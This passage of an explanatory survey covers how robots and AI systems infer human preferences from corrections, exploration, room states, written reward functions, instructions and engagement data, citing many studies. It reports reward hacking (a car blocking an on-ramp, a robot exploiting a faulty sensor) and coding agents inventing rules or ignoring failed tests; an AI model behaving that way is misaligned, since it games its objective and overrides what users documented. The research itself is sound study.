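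Language models could draw on what they know about the speaker and the situation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate how many more blue dots than yellow ones a noisy image contained. The models then saw a number from another player with an easier image. They were told either that it was the player's advice or that they had secretly seen the player's own answer. Both models moved their estimates further toward the number when they had secretly seen it than when it was advice, as people do. They also moved further when the two players shared a reward than when they were competing.

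Here, deliberate communication was weaker evidence than incidental behavior, because an adviser may have a reason to mislead. The models weighed such motives well in simple scenarios that stated the speaker's incentives. On 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube, their judgments had a correlation below 0.2 with those of a rational model. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved their judgments substantially.

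Noticing how someone communicates is also different from acting on it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 build block structures for two speakers. Each speaker left out a color or a number in 12 of 20 instructions. With "Pragmatic Pia", the builder could always fill the gap by copying the previous structure. With "Literal Lisa", that guess was wrong in 8 of the 12 cases. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Guessing scores better than asking on average only if the guess is right more than 75% of the time, so a builder should ask Lisa about every gap and Pia about none.

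| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa, on a scale of 1 to 4 | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The confidence ratings come from a separate run in which the models couldn't ask questions. GPT-5.1 distinguished the speakers most clearly but asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap and lost about 59 points with Pia by asking for answers it could have guessed. People in a similar task did adjust to the speaker. Those who asked any questions did so on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three found Pia easier to follow but attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information.

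## Exploration, accidents and unexplained behavior

A literal person and a pedagogic one both know what they want and are reasonably good at getting it, but much recorded behavior comes from people who fit neither description. They bump into things, push a machine for reasons it cannot represent, and try things to find out whether they like them. A learner that treats every such act as a choice or a lesson will learn things that nobody meant to convey.

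### Pushes that no known goal explains

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a woman, and she pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's model of what people want includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use this case to argue that a robot should ask whether any goal it can represent explains a push, as well as which goal explains it best. If an easier push would have had the same effect, the person probably meant to correct something else, or "possibly nothing at all". An extended version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), calls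 the robot's measure of this situational confidence. It is the β of the noisily rational model, but the robot estimates it from each push, whereas designers usually fix it in advance:

P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × [θ · Φ + λ × ‖push‖²])

Here Φ lists the features of the path that would result from the push, such as the cup's height, and θ holds the weight the person puts on each feature. Both count as costs, so the person prefers lower totals. The last term is her effort, weighted by λ. Among pushes that produce the same features, the θ term is identical and cancels out. The robot can therefore estimate β before it knows what she wants:

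β = k / (2λ × (‖push‖² − ‖easiest push‖²))

The easiest push is the weakest one that would have changed the features in the same way, and k is the number of directions in which the person can push. If k = 2, λ = 1 and only downward force lowers the cup, someone who pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.8 has a β of about 1.6. If the sideways force is 4, β falls to about 0.06, because most of the effort did nothing to lower the cup.

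The robot then goes through these steps:

1. It works out how the push would change the rest of its path.
2. It measures the change in each feature it knows about.
3. It finds the easiest push with the same effect and calculates β.
4. From β and the size of the change, it estimates w, the probability that a feature it knows about explains the push.
5. It updates its weights and plans a new path.

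The update is

new θ = old θ − α × w × (Φ after the push − Φ before it)

where α sets the size of the step. At w = 1 this is the ordinary rule for learning from corrections, and at w = 0 the robot ignores the push. As with the shoes by the door, the robot discounts an act by averaging over two explanations of it.

To find out what values of β to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's height, its distance from their bodies, or the angle of the cup. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017) and close to zero otherwise. People often changed a second feature by accident, so the robot calculates β for each feature separately.

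Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot's model left out the feature that needed correcting. Each participant used a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed, without knowing how either worked. When the model left out the feature, the robot that estimated β followed a path significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001). When the model included it, the two robots did equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it as better at understanding them or finishing the task. That is what one would expect, since a robot that ignores a push avoids learning something wrong but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

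### Accident or unknown value

These experiments used only deliberate pushes, so they don't show how the method handles real accidents. A low β could come from someone stumbling against the arm or from someone pushing it to keep hot coffee away from a child. β doesn't distinguish these cases, though the robot should ignore the push only in the first case.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low for every goal, a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask, while one carrying out a task for her could ignore the push and continue. Asking is safer if the robot can use an answer that isn't on its list of features. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions*, which estimates how reliably a person has taught each feature, can only ask about features it already has. Repetition could also help, because stumbles should push the arm in various directions, whereas someone protecting a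 child will keep pushing it away from the same place.

A high β can mislead too, because a stumble that presses straight down looks like an efficient request to lower the cup. Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem with full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could explain their paths by efficiency, closeness to the table, distance from the laptop, or a mixture of these. When people were protecting the laptop, the right goal got a high β in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping coffee away from their own bodies, a goal missing from the robot's model, β was low for every goal. But when they started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop.

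Competent people can also look careless. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's height along the path, so the ideal demonstration would have lowered the cup at once and kept it just above the table for the rest of the path. A single natural demonstration therefore left the goal uncertain, although all 12 together identified it.

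A robot that relied on β alone might misread teachers even more badly. It would interpret their detours and loops as evidence that their behavior had little to do with any goal in its model, and so might give the least weight to a demonstration meant to teach it.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The choices someone makes early on, while still exploring, are weak evidence of what she will end up preferring. Suppose Maya can have soup or curry for lunch and has never tried either. Over ten days she has soup, curry, soup, soup, and then curry six times. A learner assumes that her preferences are settled, that the better lunch is worth 1 more to her, and that β = 1. Each lunch then multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.7. After four days the learner assigns an 88% probability to her preferring soup, and after ten days it assigns a 98% probability to her preferring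 curry.

The learner gets the right answer in the end, but it ignores the order of Maya's choices. If she had eaten curry for seven days and then soup for three, it would still assign 98% probability to her preferring curry. A learner that modeled her as trying things out would assign a higher probability to her having discovered that she liked soup.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a robot could help someone like Maya. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In their version, the person asks for an option and the robot decides which one she gets. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

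They simulated people who used five strategies to choose among four options, each of which paid either 1 or 0. After five choices, a robot that modeled the person's learning always had a better estimate of the rewards than one that assumed she already knew the best option and occasionally slipped. For three of the strategies, the second robot's estimate was worse than the guess it had started with. The researchers then measured how much each robot changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds:

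| How the simulated person chose | Robot with the right model of her learning | Robot that assumed she already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same again after a reward, otherwise a different one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy strategy that psychologists use as a model of people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
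| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The mistaken robot did harm in four of the five cases. One reason is that a learner's mistakes can reinforce themselves. If Maya's first curry is bad, she asks for soup. A robot that serves whatever she has requested most will keep serving soup, and she never finds out that curry is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and robot like this can get stuck on the worse option permanently. In a variant where the robot could either choose for the person or let her choose, the trained robot first had her try every option, then watched what she picked, and then kept choosing that for her.

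The second strategy in the table is poor on its own, because the person abandons even the best option whenever it gives no reward. But each request reveals whether she got a reward in the previous round, so in principle the robot can do as well as if it had seen the rewards. With the robot's help, this person fell 3.5 points short of always having the best option, while the best unassisted strategy fell 3.2 short. Her choices are more useful to the robot than those of a better player whose choices reveal less, even though she isn't trying to teach it anything.

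All of these people were simulated, and the robot needed a fairly accurate model of how they learned. Training the robot with people who used the second strategy lowered the total reward of those who used the first by 0.60.

### When someone drops an option

Someone who already knows that she prefers curry will order it every day, so her orders don't show how much less she likes soup. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that someone still learning what she likes can reveal this through how long she keeps trying an option before giving it up.

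One strategy the paper considers is to try all the remaining options equally often and drop any whose average reward falls behind the leader's by at least

2 × √(2 ln T / t)

where T is the total number of choices she will make and t is how often she has tried each remaining option. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and T is 1,000. If she drops an option after 100 tries, its average was about 0.74 below the leader's. If she drops it after 400, the gap was about 0.37. An observer who knows her strategy can therefore estimate the gap without seeing a single reward.

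Guo and colleagues prove that an observer's error in estimating an option's reward can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the explorer is expected to try that option. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many tries, so an observer learns little about the options that a person rejects after little exploration. To estimate rewards, the observer also needs the explorer's strategy to respond to what she finds. If she samples at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best option, her choices show which option did best but not by how much.

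The order of a person's choices is also informative in tasks with many steps. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) give the example of Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game whose rules he doesn't know. They assume that each time Alice revises her strategy, she favors the moves that would turn out best if she then kept to her old strategy. Bob has seen how she played before, so he can work out how much of a move's appeal comes from what she would do afterwards and attribute the rest to the move itself.

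In a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68, a simulated learner improved from −19.7 to 0.72 in one revision. An observer that knew both strategies exactly used them alone to recover rewards that led it to the best possible score. Other observers had only 1,000 recorded moves from each stage and a wrong model of how the learners learned. They still outscored three of four kinds of learner, and scored 3.65 against 3.99 for the fourth.

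Later methods make other assumptions about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers rewards from a series of changes to the learner's strategy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learner's update rule and step size, which nobody knows for a person making an everyday choice such as what to eat for lunch.

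Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that what an observer can infer about preferences depends heavily on such assumptions. Suppose an observer knows only that a film viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, as when she samples many genres before settling on thrillers. The observer can do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her favorite, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she likes the other options. An accurate estimate becomes possible if she is noisily rational about her current estimates, those estimates approach the truth fast enough, and the observer knows her rationality parameter β and the sum of the rewards. The observer can then use her continuing mistakes to infer how she ranks the options she usually passes over.

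### Values in the state of a room

Considering only lessons and competent choices would also discard evidence about values that nobody thinks to teach. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. If the robot treated her request as a complete lesson, it would take her silence as a sign that the vase didn't matter. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been taking care not to break it.

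Suppose a person can cross a room by two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a one-in-two chance of breaking it on each crossing until it breaks. After one crossing, an intact vase is therefore twice as probable if she cares about it as if she doesn't, and after ten crossings it is 1,024 times as probable. A carpet looks the same whichever way she walks, so its condition isn't evidence of whether she likes carpets. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) makes a similar point about a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it.

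Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by adding up every history that could have led to the present state:

P(state now | R) = Σ P(history | R), over all histories that end in that state

The algorithm looks for the reward function R that makes the present state most probable, assuming that Alice is noisily rational, and the robot then combines R with her request. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also picked apples without any instructions, because it found two in a basket that had started out empty. In another world, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot put the remaining battery in the train when the train needed power. A robot that only avoided changing things left the apples on the trees and let the train stop. However, the algorithm also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because it could hardly distinguish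 that from her wanting the train to run.

The method fails when the person had no opportunity to do damage. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered some routes on which she would have broken the vase.

The robot also needs to estimate roughly how long Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, it becomes surer that she cares about the vase but less sure that she wants apples, since someone who wanted them would have picked more than two in that time. Accidents can also mislead the robot. If Alice had once knocked the vase over by mistake, the robot would treat the pieces on the floor as evidence that she didn't care about the vase.

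These worlds were tiny, and the robot had to know exactly how they worked and which features might matter. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by training neural networks to pick out features and to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In physics simulations, the algorithm could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single moment of an expert's performance. Even a perfect version would miss some values, because people also want things that no one arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air.

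## Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a written reward function, one of the most explicit instructions a person can give a robot, is only evidence about what its designer wants, because she chose it with particular situations in mind. The same would be true if an engineer wrote a reward function to make a robot protect a vase.

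In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that favors getting there quickly and keeping off the grass, and it works everywhere she tries it. When the robot later comes across lava, the function assigns it a value that Alice never considered, and the robot may drive straight in. Her function is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward she has in mind.

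In this example, a single instruction has both instructive and incidental parts. Alice chose the numbers for grass and dirt to make the robot behave in a certain way, but the number for lava is a by-product. A robot that took the reward function as a complete lesson, as preschoolers took the demonstration of the squeaking toy, would assume that she chose the number for lava deliberately too.

### From the written reward to the true one

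The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better it makes the robot behave, by her own standards, in the environment she is designing for:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

Here w holds the true weights, which represent how much Alice values each feature of the robot's behavior. φ lists the average value of each feature when the robot follows the proxy in the design environment, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Their product, w · φ, is the true reward for that behavior. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person chooses among reward functions instead of actions. A higher β describes a more skillful designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix β in advance, whereas a robot that uses situational confidence estimates it from each push.

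Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · φ′), over every proxy the designer could have written

Dividing by Z(w) compares the proxy Alice wrote with all the others she could have written. Without this step, a reward function that gave every path a high score would look like the best explanation of anything she did. But Z(w) is hard to compute. There may be infinitely many possible proxies, and finding φ′ for each one means working out how the robot would behave if it followed that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways:

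- The robot samples a limited number of proxies, plans its behavior under each, and adds up the results.
- The robot sums over possible paths instead of possible proxies. In effect, it works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy in the design environment, pretends that she demonstrated this behavior β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Under the second approximation, the robot keeps only the behavior that the written function produces in the places Alice considered, and ignores what the function implies about anywhere else.

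### Why the lava stays uncertain

Suppose that Alice's design map has two routes to the target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. Each square loses her 1 point for the time it takes. The robot doesn't know whether a square of grass loses her another point, or whether a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points to her. That makes six possible true rewards, which the robot considers equally likely, and Alice could write down any of them. She writes down the one in which each square of grass loses an extra point and lava is worth 0.

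With that proxy, the robot takes the dirt route, which earns −6. If grass really does cost extra, the grass route would have earned −8, so Alice had a good reason to write a proxy that leads to the dirt. If it doesn't, the grass route would have earned −4, and her proxy was a mistake. At β = 1, the robot's beliefs after reading the proxy are:

| | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 |
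|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs extra | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Grass costs nothing extra | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The robot is now 88% sure that grass carries an extra penalty, but it has learned nothing about lava, because no number Alice wrote for lava would have changed what the robot did on her map. Assuming a better designer (β = 3) raises its belief in the grass penalty to 99.8% but leaves the three values for lava equally likely.

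Now the robot has to choose between a three-square shortcut that crosses one square of lava and a six-square detour over dirt. Taken literally, the proxy favors the shortcut, which scores −3 to the detour's −6. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives the same answer, since the possible values of lava average to zero. Uncertainty therefore protects the robot only if its planner avoids risk. The planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use samples some reward functions from the robot's beliefs and looks for the path with the best worst case. The shortcut could score as low as −13 and the detour no lower than −6, so the robot takes the detour.

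The robot also needs to know which maps Alice used to test her proxy. If its records wrongly included a map with this lava shortcut, it would infer that a designer who wanted to avoid lava would almost certainly not have given it a zero. The probability it assigns to lava being harmful would fall from one third to about 0.1%, and it would drive into the lava.

### Tests in Lavaland

The researchers built small grid worlds called Lavaland. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. They measured how often a robot's path touched lava.

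In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava, but the proxy's weight on it was arbitrary. Another version modeled reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer would not want. The robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design map, but on the test map some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot went to these squares if the proxy relied on the wrong sensor. A robot using inverse reward design inferred that Alice might as well have put her weights on the other sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

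In two harder versions, the robot had no label for lava. Each terrain type produced its own pattern across 50 raw measurements, and the simulated designer had examples only of dirt, grass and target squares. The proxy scored the raw measurements directly in one version and the output of a classifier in the other. The classifier had to sort every square into one of the three familiar types.

Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took their reward function literally, though the paper gives these results only in a chart. All the robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could evaluate it.

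Worst-case planning needed adjustment to work well because its choices depend on where the zero point for reward is set. If staying still scores zero under every possible reward function, the robot will move only when moving scores above zero under all of them. The researchers got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behavior on the design map, so that when the robot was uncertain, it tried to do what it would have done there.

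A cautious robot also misses opportunities. If lava had been worth +10, the shortcut would have earned 7 points and the detour would still have lost 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. The problem would be worse in a home, where a robot that avoided everything its designer hadn't considered might refuse to cross a new rug.

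The researchers supplied the proxies in these tests themselves, without an outside designer. They picked them at random in the simpler versions and chose the value of each familiar type of terrain in the harder ones. In the reviews NIPS published of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer described the test worlds as toys and wanted to see a reward that came from a person. Another asked what to do about the prior, P(w). The prior matters a great deal for lava, because reading the proxy doesn't change the robot's belief about it. A robot that didn't initially suspect that new terrain could be harmful would have taken the shortcut.

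### Asking about what the designer left out

A robot that is unsure can ask instead of keeping away. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a program that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function considers only price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a layover when she would prefer a $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the program picks the nonstop, and she thinks she has finished. The next time she travels, the program books a cheaper overnight flight because she forgot to penalize those.

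Plain inverse reward design shows only that the $7 flight was the best one on offer, not whether Alice would rather fly overnight or pay more. Alice is then given a choice between two reward functions that ignore stops and differ in how they treat price and overnight travel. One would book the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight but prefers the daytime one, so the program infers that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight. Her original silence about overnight travel was an oversight, but her answer is deliberate because the question makes her consider it.

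Comparing options that nobody would choose can reveal much more than learning which option is best. If ten reward functions each lead to different behavior, there are ten possible choices for the best one and over 3.6 million possible rankings of all ten.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of question. A *discrete query* asks the designer to pick from a short list of reward functions, and she can judge them by looking at the behavior each produces. A *feature query* fixes most of the weights and asks her to set one or a few, perhaps with a slider. The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

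gain = uncertainty about her answer − the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew her true reward

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two answers Alice might give to a question. Her answer provides one bit of information about her true reward if that reward determines her answer, and no information if she would toss a coin regardless of her reward.

The researchers tested this with simulated designers in two settings. One offered 100 flights described by 20 features, and the other was a grid with 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behavior, in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than plain inverse reward design. Choosing questions for how informative they were reduced regret substantially further.

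In a further test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features, such as a layover mattering more on an overnight flight. The program could still learn this reward from simple questions if the reward functions it considered included interactions. When it treated every feature separately, it reached high confidence in its conclusions but performed badly on new tasks.

Asking the designer to choose between reward functions would not have kept the robot out of the lava, as Mindermann and colleagues point out. A question could bring up overnight flights because they were available during design, but the designer's answers can't reveal anything about terrain that the design environment doesn't contain. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the robot propose new environments. After each proposal, the designer revises her reward function so that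 it works in the new environment too.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution wrote reward functions over four rounds. The car broke the fewest driving rules under the final reward functions when the robot had proposed the most informative environments, compared with random environments or ones crowded with obstacles. The informative environments did not always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so a person still has to think of hazards such as lava and include them in the simulator.

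### One reward function for each situation

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the idea with ordinary people. Designers usually adjust one reward function until it works in every test environment, and fixing one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues instead had people write a separate function for each environment. If each function is evidence only about the environment its designer was looking at, a robot can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods:

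P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

Thirty online workers used both methods to design rewards for a grid world, and another 60 did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, designing the functions separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Most people also found it easier. Part of the benefit came from treating the written function as evidence, which improved the grid-world results even when people wrote a single function, though writing separate functions still did significantly better.

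Separate reward functions helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every environment contained all five, people had to weigh them all at once with either method, and the two methods performed about the same. The task was also easier than real design because the researchers showed people the path the robot should take, whereas real designers must also work out what they want.

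All these methods assume that a proxy works fairly well where its designer tested it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies cases where it doesn't. In a traffic simulation, a designer who wants traffic to flow rewards a high average speed. The self-driving cars then block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge in front of them. A robot using inverse reward design would assume that the designer was competent and meant to produce this behavior, so it would count the blocked ramp as evidence of what she wants.

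Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the proxy reward function but learn a correction to add to it. People compare pairs of recordings, one from a system that follows the current reward function and one from an ordinary reference system, and choose the better one. The method is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where people agree with it and, where they disagree, to favor lowering the score of the bad behavior over raising the score of the good. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes, it matched or beat every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons. A simulated person made the comparisons in these tests, but the results suggest that a poor proxy can still be a useful starting point if people can judge the behavior it produces.

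### Advice for this case or for every case

Most people never write a reward function, but they do tell others what to do. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats a sentence as a proxy reward. For example, a guide helping a tourist pick mushrooms could give an instruction, "Take the spotted red one", which helps with the patch in front of them, or a description, "Spotted mushrooms are good", which will also help in patches the guide hasn't seen.

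The guide's choice depends on her horizon H, the number of patches she has in mind:

value of a sentence = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

At a horizon of H = 1, only the present patch counts. At H = 4, the other patches make up three quarters of the value, and descriptions are usually the better choice. A listener who knows H can therefore tell how widely to apply what the speaker said. If the listener doesn't know H, it is risky to assume that the speaker meant to give general advice. In simulations where the speaker considered only the present patch, listeners who assumed a longer horizon generalized too much and did worse than those who took the speaker's words literally.

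A safer listener infers the horizon and the reward together. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about this patch, while a description suggests that she is thinking further ahead. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to talk so AI will learn* on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, who knew whether each tourist would visit one, two or four patches. People mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more.

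On new patches, a literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79 from this advice. Listeners who assumed a fixed horizon of one or four patches earned more than that, but less than a listener who inferred the horizon, who earned 0.94. Surprisingly, a listener who knew the number of patches on the tourist's itinerary earned slightly less than the one who inferred it, at 0.93. People evidently didn't always speak with the stated number of patches in mind, so their words were a slightly better guide to their purpose than that number was.

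### Prompts and specifications

Language models also learn from proxy rewards. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains, developers often train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to score highly on it. They assume that a higher proxy reward means a higher true reward. They therefore take the proxy literally, even for answers unlike any that people have rated. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from an existing model's behavior, which can work well if that model is already good, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. Like worst-case planning, the penalty keeps the system close to what is familiar, but it doesn't depend on which features the raters had considered.

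*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same distinction to prompts, treating the prompt as the proxy reward and the user's intent as the true one. The difference between them includes requirements the user took for granted and alternatives she had already rejected without writing down why.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, measured how well AI agents fill such gaps. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out and its owner asks an agent to add a retry. But the logs show that payments usually go through even when the checkout times out, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner deliberately addresses the timeouts but doesn't mention double charges because she doesn't know about them.

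The researchers built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two of them, and the agent could discover the rest from the project's files or by running experiments. They told agents either to follow the instruction literally or to treat it as evidence and investigate. In a third condition, they gave agents the full specification. The table shows the share of requirements that four of the models met on their first attempt.

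| Model | Follow the instruction literally | Treat it as evidence | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% |

Across eight leading models, treating the instruction as evidence raised this share by 16 to 34 percentage points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the literal agents were told not to infer anything, an instruction few real users would give. Even the agents that investigated rarely completed a task. Their rate of meeting all five requirements was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with the full specification.

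These agents had an easier problem than the robot facing lava because the project always contained the missing information. Real projects often contain it too. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have come from the project.

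The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by agents that were supposed to treat the instruction as evidence. In 21, a test run revealed the problem but the agent never fixed it. In 10, the agent acted on a user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. In 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one the project documented. An agent allowed to go beyond the user's words can therefore follow its own guess instead of what the user wants.

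## Clicks, chats and ratings

The owner of the failing checkout wrote an instruction and meant an agent to follow it. Companies also train recommendation systems and chatbots on records people leave with much less thought, such as how long they watched a video or what they typed after an unhelpful answer. In other cases, companies pay people to compare answers specifically so that a model can learn from their choices.

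### Watching and clicking

Someone scrolling through posts may be looking for news, passing the time or following a habit. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way relies on the assumption that people want more of whatever holds their attention.

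*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares inferring what users want from their clicks to a party host refilling a bowl of chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or she may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The noisily rational model can't help the host because it assumes that people's mistakes are random and average out over many choices, whereas impulse pushes the guest toward another chip every time.

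Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's satisfaction as what she wants. She sees one item after another:

- After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and she then carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay.
- The considered self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability q.
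- Each item takes up time that would be worth W to her elsewhere.

On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and impulse then carries her through another p/(1 − p). This gives

average items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If her satisfaction would be negative, she stays away altogether. Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items watched | Satisfaction |
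|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compulsive | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairly compulsive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Not compulsive, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

If a service makes its content more compulsive, a person views eight items instead of five, but their satisfaction falls from 5 to 2. If it makes the content more interesting instead, the person also views eight items, but their satisfaction rises to 8. The service can't tell from the length of a visit which change it has made. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, viewing peaks at ten items, where satisfaction reaches zero, and then the person abruptly quits.

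Compulsive content can sometimes be good for people. If each item also becomes more valuable as p rises, so that v = 2 + p, satisfaction climbs from 5 to 6.5 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at p = 0.9. A service therefore needs evidence besides viewing time to know whether its content is good for users.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Milli and colleagues collected that kind of evidence in February 2023 from 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

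The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers vary from post to post. Compared with the most recent posts, the ones Twitter selected expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). People valued the selected political posts 0.18 SD less than the recent ones, yet earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

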